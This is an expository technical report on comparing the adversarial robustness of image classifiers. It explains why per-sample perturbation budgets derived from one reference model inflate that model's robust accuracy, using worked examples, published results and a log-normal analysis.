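# Comparing adversarial robustness across models when perturbation budgets are set per sample

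## What is being compared when one model is called more robust than another?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A robustness test limits how much an attacker may change each picture, lets the attacker search within that limit for a change that produces a wrong label, and counts the pictures on which the attacker fails. Researchers rank models by that count. Usually the same limit applies to every picture and every model. Some tests instead set a separate limit for each picture, based on how one particular model behaves. If that model is also in the comparison, its score depends partly on the rule that set the limits.

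*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) explains adversarial examples using a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels "panda". An adversarial example is a second image that looks the same to a person but that the classifier labels wrongly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made such an image for a classifier called GoogLeNet in a single step. They computed whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the classifier's error, then moved every number by 0.007 in the direction that increased it. This amount corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, and it was enough to change GoogLeNet's label.

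The reason such a small change is enough is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the picture consists of n numbers and the weights have an average magnitude of m, moving each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no number moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem.

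### How large is a change?

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, which makes 3,072 numbers. An attacker changes the image by adding a second list of the same length, and a norm measures the size of that second list as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original image and the changed one.

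The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change, measured by a stated norm, that the attacker may make to an input. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which evaluators commonly rescale to the range from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, each by up to eight steps, or about 3 per cent of the full range. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half the full range, or all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, uses both of these budgets for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These budgets are all fixed, meaning that the same ε applies to every sample and every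 model.

Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same under any permitted change. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports finding no rigorous argument for the customary ℓ∞ value of about 0.03 (8/255 is 0.031), and points out that the same reason would support other values. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, also wanted changes too small to affect how a human would label the picture, but they chose 20/255 for CIFAR-10. The right size also depends on the data. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that people can often still read a handwritten digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable.

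The same guide treats the budget as one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong label or a specific one, and may know every parameter of the model (the "white-box" setting) or only be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. The norm and the budget describe what the attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model even in work that isn't about security, because without one a claim of robustness can't be falsified. If a model's designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, breaking the model with a small ℓ∞ change that exceeds that ℓ2 limit is informative but does not refute their claim.

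Two models must therefore be compared under the same threat model. They give an example of a meaningless comparison, between a model built to resist ℓ∞ changes and one built to resist ℓ0 changes, where ℓ0 counts how many numbers the attacker altered. A budget that varies from picture to picture still describes what the attacker can do, so the rule that generates it also belongs in the threat model. Two models that face the same list of per-picture budgets formally face the same threat, but this does not establish that the list treats them alike.

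### From distances to robust accuracy

For a given model and a sample x with a known correct label, the minimal adversarial distance d(x) is the size of the smallest change to x that makes the model misclassify it. If the model already misclassifies x, d(x) is zero. If a panda picture has a distance of 5/255, no change within a budget of 4/255 will make the model misclassify it, but some change within a budget of 8/255 will.

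Some papers define the distance differently. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's current label, whether or not that label is correct, and Bastani and colleagues do the same. On that definition, a classifier that labels every picture "panda" is perfectly robust, because no perturbation changes its label. If we instead measure the distance to misclassification, and there are ten equally common classes, the same classifier has a distance of zero on nine pictures in ten. The rest of this report uses distance to misclassification, so that a model gets no credit for keeping a wrong label.

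A classifier can also have perfect accuracy and almost no robustness. Fawzi and colleagues construct images that each show a single vertical or horizontal line, then brighten every pixel of the vertical ones by a tiny amount a and darken every pixel of the horizontal ones by a. A linear classifier that only adds up the brightness sorts these images without error. Yet the smallest ℓ2 change that flips its answer on any of them is a times the square root of the number of pixels, or 0.05 with 25 pixels and a = 0.01. A slightly more flexible classifier that responds to the direction of the line is also perfectly accurate, but fooling it requires visibly altering the line.

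Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed samples that a model classifies correctly, which is the share with d(x) above zero. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under every change within the budget. The two definitions lead directly to the identity on which the comparison of models rests:

robust accuracy = the share of samples for which d(x) > ε(x)

Here ε(x) is the budget for sample x, and d(x) is the size of the smallest successful change to it. An attack on x must fail if d(x) is larger than ε(x) and can succeed otherwise, so robust accuracy is the share of samples for which d(x) > ε(x). *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states this identity for a fixed budget. Ten years earlier, Bastani and colleagues gave its complement, the probability that the distance is at most ε. The identity also holds for a per-sample budget, an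 ε that differs from sample to sample by a stated rule, because the argument considers each sample separately.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because a sample the model misclassifies without any perturbation has a distance of zero and fails at every budget. If a model has 90 per cent clean accuracy and 60 per cent robust accuracy, its robust error is 40 per cent, and 10 points of that are errors it makes without an attack.

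"More robust" can also be shorthand for a claim about two lists of distances, one for each model, and a list can be reduced to a single number in several ways. Robust accuracy at one budget records only which distances exceed that budget. Carlini and colleagues mention the mean or median distance as a common alternative. The 2018 paper *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* prefers the median, which it describes as the size of change at which the model's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. It adds that the median needs no threshold and that a threshold can bias the results. Bastani and colleagues proposed reporting both the frequency of failures within ε and the average distance among those failures, to distinguish a model that fails just below ε from one that fails under very small changes. The robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the size of a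 fixed budget, keeps the whole distribution of distances.

All of this depends on d(x), which nobody knows for networks of practical size. If an attack finds a successful change of size s, then d(x) is at most s, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound, since a better search might have succeeded. Measured distances, and any robust accuracy computed from them, are therefore upper bounds. The gap can be appreciable even on a tiny network. For a small digit classifier where the exact minimum could be computed, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) reports that it averaged 0.038, compared with 0.042 for the attack.

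*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging change within a given ε, so it only tests whether the model fails at that ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds and returns its size, which an evaluator can compare with any budget, fixed or per-sample.

### A budget taken from a reference model

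One way to give each sample its own budget is to pick a reference model, measure its distance on every sample, and multiply each distance by a constant c, called the scaling factor. If c is 0.5, the attacker may change each picture by half of what it takes to fool the reference model on that picture.

Suppose we compare two models on three pictures, with A as the reference model and c = 0.5. The ℓ∞ distances below are invented and are in units of 1/255.

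| Picture | Distance for A | Budget (0.5 × A's distance) | Distance for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

By the identity, A classifies all three pictures correctly under attack, because each of its distances is twice the budget. B classifies the first two correctly but not the third, which it misclassifies even without a perturbation. Robust accuracy is 3/3 for A and 2/3 for B. With a fixed budget of 3 steps instead, A fails on picture 1, B still fails only on picture 3, and both score 2/3.

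An evaluator chooses both the budget and which samples to count. Carlini and colleagues observe that practice differs even on whether a wrong answer after the attack counts as an adversarial example if the model had already misclassified the picture. When *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares attacks by average distance, it averages over the pictures that the model first classified correctly and the attack then broke. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* includes every picture, with a distance of zero for those the model already gets wrong and infinity for those on which the attack fails. For model B, the first convention gives an average distance of 4 and the second gives 2.7.

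In comparisons between models, an evaluator can also restrict the count to the common-correct subset, the samples that every compared model classifies correctly before any attack. In the example this removes picture 3. The choice of samples and the choice of budget are independent of each other, so the same six distances allow four different tests:

| Samples counted | Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
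|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Half of A's distance | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| All three | Fixed at 3 steps | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Pictures 1 and 2 | Half of A's distance | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Pictures 1 and 2 | Fixed at 3 steps | 1/2 | 2/2 |

Model A wins the first test, model B wins the last, and they tie on the other two, although neither model changed between tests.

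## Where do per-sample budgets come from, and why use them?

Images differ in how much they can change before they show something else, and a fixed budget doesn't account for this. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) illustrates the problem with two CIFAR-10 photographs. The first shows a bird, but some images within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 of it show a deer, so a classifier that answered "bird" for every image within that distance would be wrong about those. The second shows a deer, and it still looks like one after changes much larger than 8/255. An ε of 8/255 is therefore too large for the first photograph and needlessly small for the second.

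Balaji and colleagues show a selection of such ambiguous pictures but don't count them, and there is some evidence on the other side. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) cites measurements showing that images of different classes are usually more than twice the customary ε apart, in datasets ranging from handwritten digits to a subset of ImageNet. If so, the neighbourhoods of radius ε around images of different classes don't overlap, and a classifier could in principle be accurate and robust on all of the images. Both findings can be true, because the measurements concern pictures that are in the datasets, and the deer near the bird is not in the training set. The separation means that a budget of 8/255 doesn't force errors on the dataset's own pictures, but a person still might not call every image within 8/255 of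 the bird a bird.

Another reason to let ε vary is that in some fields nobody knows what ε should be. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu, 2023) considers models that make decisions such as whether to approve a loan. A small change to an application might be an attempt to fool the model, or it might reflect a real improvement in the applicant's ability to repay. We can look at an altered photograph and judge whether it still shows a bird, but we can't check a row of financial data that way. If a method learns a separate radius for each record, the developer doesn't have to guess one number for all of them.

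### Radii that the training process sets

Several methods use per-sample budgets to train a model. In ordinary adversarial training, the model learns to correctly label training pictures that an attack has perturbed within a fixed ε. This makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean pictures, by as much as 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, according to Balaji and colleagues. They attribute the lost accuracy to using the same ε for every picture, since training a model to ignore all changes within 8/255 of a bird picture can also train it to mislabel deer.

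Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training (IAAT) stores a radius for each training image and updates it once per epoch (one pass through the training data). It first attacks the image with a radius slightly larger than the stored one. If the model still classifies the image correctly, the larger radius becomes the candidate. If not, IAAT attacks again at the stored radius. The candidate is then the stored radius if the model classifies the image correctly, and a slightly smaller radius if it doesn't. The new stored radius is 90 per cent of the old one plus 10 per cent of the candidate. On CIFAR-10, the candidate is 1.9/255 above or below the stored radius, or equal to it, so a radius of 8/255 can change to 8.19/255 or 7.81/255 in one epoch, or stay the same.

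A newly initialised network classifies at random, so nearly every attack on it succeeds and the radii would quickly shrink. To prevent this, Balaji and colleagues begin with a few epochs at a fixed radius, 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They also leave a picture unperturbed while the model misclassifies it. The average radius settles near 11/255, with some pictures' radii well above 8/255 and others below it. Pictures with small radii often look ambiguous to people too.

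Ideally, the radius would be the distance from a picture to the nearest image that really belongs to another class. Nobody can compute that distance, so IAAT checks whether an attack fools the model being trained. The stored radius therefore follows the model's minimal adversarial distance, and reflects the distance between real classes only as far as the model has learned where those classes lie. A picture of a bird that looks nothing like a deer will still get a small radius if the model is easy to fool on it.

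Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA) uses the model's distance more directly, by trying to increase it. As Hardy and colleagues describe the method, each correctly classified sample adds a penalty of

max(0, d_max − d(x))

where d_max is a distance beyond which further improvement earns nothing. With d_max at 12/255, a picture at a distance of 5/255 adds a penalty of 7/255 and a picture at 15/255 adds none. Misclassified samples add an ordinary classification loss instead, multiplied by a constant that sets its weight. Because d(x) is unknown, MMA estimates it by running attacks of different sizes to find roughly where the model begins to fail.

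Customized Adversarial Training (CAT) keeps IAAT's method of raising and lowering the radius but also changes the labels. Normally the training target gives the correct class a probability of 1. CAT lowers that probability for samples with larger radii, to allow for the uncertainty that larger perturbations introduce. Bai and colleagues say this is meant to prevent over-confident predictions.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, avoid the search for a radius altogether and calculate one from the model's output on the clean picture. Their first formula is

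ε(x) = (8/255) × exp(α × m(x))

where m(x) is the probability the model gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class, and α controls how strongly the radius varies. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 they set α to 0.58. A picture that the model classifies correctly with full confidence has m = 1 and gets a radius of about 14.3/255. If the model is equally sure of a wrong class, m is −1 and the radius is about 4.5/255.

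Their second formula replaces m(x) with a measure of how far all the class probabilities lie from that of the correct class. This measure is never negative, so no radius falls below 8/255. Oddly, with ten classes and the paper's α of 0.62, a picture that the model confidently misclassifies gets a radius of about 9.7/255, more than the 8/255 for a picture on which the model is completely undecided.

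Both methods give larger radii to pictures that are easy for the model, but Fakorede and colleagues do so for a different reason than Balaji and colleagues. They argue that under a uniform radius, the training attack raises the model's error least on easy pictures, so the model learns less from them, and that larger changes make those pictures useful again. They point out that IAAT and MMA keep the perturbed samples near the model's decision boundary, while their own method pushes easy samples further. Neither method includes a check that a picture still shows the same object after a change of 14/255.

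### What budget do the final tests use?

Training with per-sample radii doesn't make a comparison unfair if the finished models are all tested at the same ε, because the radii are used only during training. Balaji and colleagues test their CIFAR-10 models at a fixed ε of 8/255. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, IAAT raises the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 (a common image network) from 83.2 to 87.3 per cent, while robust accuracy against their longest attack falls from 42.4 to 41.2 per cent.

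On ImageNet they test at four fixed budgets. The following accuracies, in per cent, are for ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family:

| Test budget | Adversarial training at 16/255 | IAAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 62.7 |
| 4/255 | 50.9 | 61.5 |
| 8/255 | 49.1 | 54.6 |
| 12/255 | 44.7 | 39.9 |
| 16/255 | 35.8 | 22.7 |

The attack had to produce a specific, randomly chosen wrong label. This is harder than producing any wrong label, so these accuracies are higher than they would be under an untargeted attack. The IAAT model has much higher clean accuracy, but its accuracy falls faster as the budget grows, so it leads up to 8/255 and trails from 12/255. Both models face the same budget in every row, so the rule that set IAAT's training radii gives neither an advantage in the test. But an evaluator who reported only one row would still determine which model looked more robust by choosing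 that row.

Fakorede and colleagues also test at fixed budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, their two formulas raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, from 47.95 per cent to 49.96 and 50.01 per cent. Bai and colleagues list results for MMA and CAT at 8/255 too. These published comparisons therefore test all four methods at fixed budgets, although the methods vary the budget in training.

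A comparison at a common ε can still be unreliable if the attack searches poorly for adversarial examples. When Fakorede and colleagues retested MMA on a larger network at 8/255, it scored 57.1 per cent against a 20-step attack, one point more than standard adversarial training. Against AutoAttack, a stronger search at the same budget, it scored 44.5 per cent, more than seven points below standard adversarial training.

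### When a network measures the size of the change

An evaluator can set per-sample budgets implicitly, without choosing a radius for each sample. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) want to allow the attacker every change that people would not notice, and they observe that the threshold for noticing a change may depend on the image. Since human perception is hard to compute, they instead use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images.

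To calculate it, they run both images through the network and record the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces. They rescale these to account for differences in magnitude and layer size, and join them into one long list, φ(x). The distance is the ℓ2 norm of the difference between the two lists:

LPIPS distance = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The attacker may use any altered image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

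Here ε is the same for every picture, but how much the attacker may change the pixels varies. For a small change δ, the distance is approximately ‖Jδ‖₂, where each entry of the matrix J is how strongly one activation responds to one pixel value near x. The more weakly the network responds to changes in a picture, the more the attacker can alter the pixels before using up the budget. The budget is therefore per-sample when measured in pixels, and the reference model is the network that computes LPIPS.

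That network can be the model under test, in which case Laidlaw and colleagues call the attack self-bounded. The limits on the attack then differ between the models being compared. Suppose that changing a picture moves model B's activations twice as far as model A's. At the same ε, the attacker can change the pixels only half as much when attacking B. This could make B look more robust even if pixel changes of the same size fool both models. B's sensitivity might also make it easier to fool, so the net effect could be to raise or lower its score. In either case, the two scores are measured under different sets of permitted changes.

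For their main evaluation, Laidlaw and colleagues use externally-bounded attacks, in which a separate network measures the change, because the bounds in self-bounded attacks vary from model to model. With an external bound, the set of permitted altered images for a given picture is the same for every tested model. They chose AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the separate network after showing people pairs of images for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. Of the networks they tried, AlexNet's distances best matched how often people saw a difference, with a correlation of 0.94.

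They did compare the two kinds of attack on a single ResNet-50, trained to resist perceptual attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large as ResNet-50's, so they set ε to 0.5 for AlexNet and 0.25 for the model itself. They also tried two projection methods, which are ways of pulling an oversized change back within the limit. The model's accuracy, in per cent, was:

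| Attack | Projection | Limit from the model itself | Limit from AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | Bisection | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| Perceptual PGD | Newton | 49.7 | 28.7 |
| Lagrangian | Bisection | 39.6 | 4.2 |
| Lagrangian | Newton | 53.8 | 2.4 |

The Lagrangian attack is far more damaging when AlexNet sets the limit, but whether Perceptual PGD becomes more or less damaging depends on the projection. Some of the gap may come from a looser budget, since doubling ε corrects only for the typical difference in scale. The experiment tests only one model, so it can't show that the choice of network used to set the limit changes a ranking of models.

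Setting budgets with an outside network may still give an advantage to models trained with that network. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model against attacks limited by AlexNet and another against attacks limited by its own activations, with training budgets of roughly comparable strength. In tests where AlexNet set the limit, the first model kept 17.8 and 4.9 per cent accuracy under the two perceptual attacks, and the second kept 13.1 and 2.1 per cent. The second model did better when a model had to withstand all four of the other attack types on the same picture, with 21.9 per cent accuracy against 16.7 for the first. This pattern could mean that training with AlexNet helps when AlexNet also sets the test limit, but the first model was also better against ordinary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, which don't involve AlexNet, so its lead may have another cause.

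### Budgets that depend on a model but not on the picture

One other design is easy to mistake for per-sample budgets because it also uses a model's behaviour to choose ε. It calibrates a single ε on an undefended model, then applies it to every model and picture. A 2021 study did this by raising ε until the undefended model's accuracy fell below 1 per cent. That model's own score is close to zero by construction, but every other model faces an ordinary fixed budget, which stays the same however weak or strong the undefended model is on a given picture.

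Calibration can still produce an uninformative ε. In the ImageNet experiments of Balaji and colleagues, an undefended ResNet-50 has only 0.64 per cent accuracy at 4/255, so this rule would set ε no higher than that. But at 4/255 the adversarially trained model is only 0.1 points below its clean accuracy, and the IAAT model is 1.2 points below its own. Comparing those two models at that budget would mostly measure the difference in their clean accuracy.

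The other design gives each model its own ε, again the same for every picture. Brendel and colleagues did this in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) to compare attacks. If three attacks run on the same model at the same ε, their success rates show which attack searches best. This comparison works even if ε differs between models, but a ranking of the models would have to account for the difference, because equal success rates at 2/255 on one model and 8/255 on another do not mean equal robustness.

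The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in an image, so an attacker can use an ℓ1 budget on a few large changes or many small ones. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ask how much of an attack's success remains when the change to any single number is capped. To answer this for a given model, they need a budget at which the uncapped attack succeeds on some images but not nearly all of them. That budget may be larger for models that resist attacks well.

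They therefore choose some of the budgets model by model. On CIFAR-10, they test a model trained against ℓ1 attacks at budgets of 4 and 12, and a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 2 and 4. On ImageNet, they test a robust model at 20 and 255. They interpret the extra, model-specific budgets only within each model and do not pool them across classifiers as shared "low" and "high" settings. Pooling would confuse differences in budget with differences between models, since the "high" budget is 12 for one model and 4 for another.

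The comparisons across types of model use shared reference budgets, 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet. At a budget of 4, one uncapped attack succeeded on 8.65 per cent of pictures for the ℓ1-trained model and 12.14 per cent for a model trained against three norms at once. The two rates cover slightly different sets of pictures, because each includes only those that its model classified correctly before the attack.

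The same paper also uses a true per-sample budget to compare two kinds of change on one model. Whenever the capped attack succeeded on a picture, Shirian and colleagues measured the ℓ1 size of the change and gave the uncapped attack that amount as its budget on the same picture. This let them check whether capped changes are more spread out or just smaller. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the median size of the largest single change was 0.306 without the cap and 0.063 with it, at almost the same total ℓ1 size, so the cap does spread the changes out.

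The uncapped attack succeeded on 99.3 per cent of these pictures, and on 96.9 per cent in the same experiment with an ImageNet model. Shirian and colleagues rightly treat these rates as a check on the procedure rather than as measurements of robustness. Each budget is the size of a change that has already fooled the model, and the uncapped attacker can use that same change, so a perfect search would succeed on every picture, however robust the model was.

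## Why does a budget taken from one model distort that model's score?

If an evaluator sets each picture's budget from one model's distances and then ranks that model against others, the budget rule largely determines that model's score.

Call the reference model A, and write d_A(x) for its minimal adversarial distance on sample x. The budget is then

ε(x) = c × d_A(x)

A model keeps its correct answer on x when its own distance exceeds the budget. Here the budget is c × d_A(x), so A survives if d_A(x) > c × d_A(x). If A classifies x correctly, d_A(x) is positive, and dividing both sides by it leaves c < 1. This condition doesn't depend on the sample, so A survives either on every sample it classifies correctly or on none of them. If A misclassifies x, its distance and the budget are both zero, and it fails whatever c is. A's robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy when c is below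 1 and is zero otherwise.

Another model, B, survives on x if d_B(x) > c × d_A(x). On the samples that A classifies correctly, this means

d_B(x) / d_A(x) > c

B's score is the share of samples on which this ratio exceeds c, so it depends on how robust B is relative to A. A's ratio is always 1, so its score depends only on c and contains no information about distances. The two scores therefore measure different things, even though they are reported side by side.

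A fixed budget doesn't have this problem, because each model's score then depends only on its own distances.

The exact form of the rule matters little. Suppose an evaluator subtracts a small amount from each of A's distances instead of multiplying by 0.9. The budget is still below d_A(x) on every sample that A classifies correctly, so A is still robust on all of them.

### Eight pictures

The following invented distances are in units of 1/255. A misclassifies picture 8 without any attack and B misclassifies picture 7.

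| Picture | Distance for A | Distance for B | Budget (0.9 × A's distance) | Does B survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 7.2 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | 9 | 10.8 | No |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | No |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 | Yes |

With A as the reference, A scores 7/7 and B scores 3/7 on the seven pictures that A classifies correctly. With B as the reference, the test uses the seven pictures that B classifies correctly. The budgets become 5.4, 2.7, 7.2, 4.5, 10.8 and 8.1 on pictures 1 to 6, and 6.3 on picture 8. A stays correct only on pictures 2, 4 and 6, so it scores 3/7, while B scores 7/7. Each model therefore scores four pictures higher than the other when the budgets come from its own distances.

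By other measures the two models are close. *Foolbox* (2017), which introduced a software package for attacking models, calls the minimum perturbation the most comparable measure of robustness and gives its average over many samples as a practical definition. If a misclassified picture counts as zero, the average is 5.9 for A and 6.25 for B. At a fixed budget of 5/255, A survives on four of the eight pictures and B on five. The distortion comes from using one model's distances as the threshold for both models, not from comparing the distances themselves.

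Changing A's robustness makes this plainer. Suppose a developer retrains A so that all its distances halve, or so that they all double, while B stays the same. With budgets of 0.9 times A's new distances, the scores on the same seven pictures are:

| A's distances | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 7/7 | 6/7 |
| As in the table above | 7/7 | 3/7 |
| Doubled | 7/7 | 1/7 |

Between the first row and the last, A becomes four times as robust, but its score stays the same. B's score falls from 6/7 to 1/7 even though B hasn't changed. An evaluator could detect A's improvement only from the drop in B's score.

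Since A already has the maximum score on these seven pictures, B can at best tie with it. B can overtake A only if the evaluator also counts pictures that A misclassifies, such as picture 8. The budget for that picture is zero, so B passes by classifying the unaltered picture correctly. Any lead B gains this way comes from clean accuracy, not robustness.

Evaluators face a similar difficulty in transfer tests, in which they construct adversarial images on one model, called the substitute, and then show them to the others. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used a model called TRADES as the substitute for attacking the others, and attacked TRADES with images constructed on a different model, PGD-AT. This avoided scoring TRADES on images constructed on it, but TRADES then faced different images from the other models.

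### Just below the distance or just above it

In the eight-picture example, raising c from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the budgets on pictures 1 to 7 to 2.2, 4.4, 6.6, 8.8, 11, 13.2 and 5.5. A now fails on all seven, so its score drops from 7/7 to 0/7. B still survives on pictures 1, 3 and 5. Its score is 3/7 for every c from 0.75 up to just under 1.2, because none of the ratios of B's distances to A's lies between those two values. The models' ranking reverses at c = 1 only because A's score changes.

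Taking each picture's budget from model A can distort A's score in either direction. On the pictures A classifies correctly, it gets a perfect score if the budget is the largest change it withstands, and zero if the budget is the smallest change that fools it. These two changes can be almost the same size.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured adversarial distances for small networks that classify handwritten digits. They used a verifier, a program that can prove no change within a given size will fool the network. Their "critical ε" is the largest change that is provably safe for a given picture. In theory, it is indistinguishably close to the minimal adversarial distance, but they could test only values 0.002 apart, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. In their example, a picture's exact critical value is 0.0035. The verifier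 finds the network safe at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, so they record 0.003.

The network would pass with a budget of 0.003 for that picture and fail with 0.005, a difference of about half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Making the same choice for every picture moves the network's score from 100 per cent to zero, while another network's score would change only on pictures where its own distance fell between the two budgets.

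The direction of the bias can depend on the tool used to measure the reference model. A verifier returns a perturbation size that the reference is proven to withstand, so using that size directly as the budget favours the reference. Using the output of a minimum-norm attack directly penalises the reference, because the attack returns the size of a change that fooled it. Multiplying that size by 0.9 is meant to bring the budget below the true distance to the decision boundary, but this can fail if the attack was weak and overestimated the distance.

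When c is close to 1, B's score is roughly the share of pictures on which B's distance is larger than A's. If the two models are equally matched on pictures that both classify correctly, each will have the larger distance on about half of them, so a fair benchmark for B is about 50 per cent. An evaluator who compares B's 50 per cent with A's 100 per cent will wrongly conclude that B is much less robust.

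### How far behind does an equally robust model fall?

To see how the gap depends on c, we need some assumption about how the ratio of distances varies from picture to picture. A convenient one is that the natural logarithm of d_B(x)/d_A(x) follows a normal distribution over the pictures that both models classify correctly. Let m be the median ratio and s the standard deviation of the logarithm. B survives when the logarithm of the ratio exceeds ln c, so its score on these pictures is

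Φ((ln m − ln c) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

If two models are equally robust (m = 1) and s = 0.5, the ratio lies between about 0.61 and 1.65 on roughly two-thirds of the pictures. At c = 0.9, −ln c / s = 0.105 / 0.5 = 0.21, and Φ(0.21) = 0.58, so B scores about 58 per cent while A scores 100. At c = 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.693 / 0.5 = 1.39, and B scores about 92 per cent. At c = 1.1, B scores 42 per cent and A scores zero.

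A smaller c therefore narrows the gap between the two models' scores, but A's score still doesn't measure its robustness. As c approaches zero, the attacker can barely change the pictures, so each model's score approaches its clean accuracy and the two models look equal.

We can also ask how much more robust than A a model has to be before it scores nearly as well. To reach 95 per cent, (ln m − ln c)/s must be at least 1.645. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.5, this requires ln m to be 0.717, or m to be about 2.05. A model with twice the reference's median distance would still come second, five points behind. For 99 per cent it would need almost three times the median distance. (If the distances themselves are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, the median ratio is also the ratio of the two medians.)

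These percentages exclude pictures that B misclassifies without an attack. If B correctly classifies 90 per cent of the pictures that A gets right, its score at c = 0.9 on all the pictures A gets right would be 0.90 × 58, or about 52 per cent.

### Is the log-normal assumption realistic?

Some evidence from small networks supports the assumption that critical ε follows a log-normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues measured the critical ε of 12 conventionally trained digit classifiers on up to 100 training pictures and 100 test pictures each. A statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of them. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues then used the log-normal as a working model for comparing networks. They needed perturbation distances for about 100 pictures to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, compared with at least 200 without the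 assumption.

The same measurements give an idea of s. If the logarithms of the two models' distances have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and a correlation of ρ, then

s² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

For a log-normal distribution, σ² equals ln(1 + (standard deviation / mean)²). Bosman and colleagues report means and standard deviations for five of their networks, and rank correlations between the networks' distances on the training images. If we treat the rank correlations as correlations of the logarithms, s is between about 0.33 and 0.63 for the ten pairs, so a value of 0.5 is plausible for networks like these.

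The networks relu_9_200 and net_256x6 illustrate the possible bias with realistic numbers. Their distributions are almost identical, with medians of about 0.064 under the log-normal assumption and s of about 0.35. At c = 0.9, whichever network an evaluator chose as the reference would score 100 per cent, and the other would score about 62 per cent.

The other pair compares relu_9_200 with a third network, net_256x2, whose median distance is about 0.034. By this measure relu_9_200 is nearly twice as robust, and s is about 0.43. When net_256x2 is the reference, it scores 100 per cent and relu_9_200 scores about 96 per cent. When relu_9_200 is the reference, it scores 100 per cent and net_256x2 scores about 11 per cent. So net_256x2 ranks first when the budgets come from its own distances, even though it is the less robust network. These four scores are calculated from published summary figures,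 and nobody has run the tests.

The percentages also can't be assumed to hold for larger models. Bosman and colleagues found that the distances for most of their adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution, and robustness rankings consist mostly of adversarially trained networks. Their test also has limited power with 100 pictures, so a failure to reject the log-normal is weak evidence for it. Even if each model's distances are log-normal, the ratio of two models' distances may not be, because it also depends on how the distances vary together.

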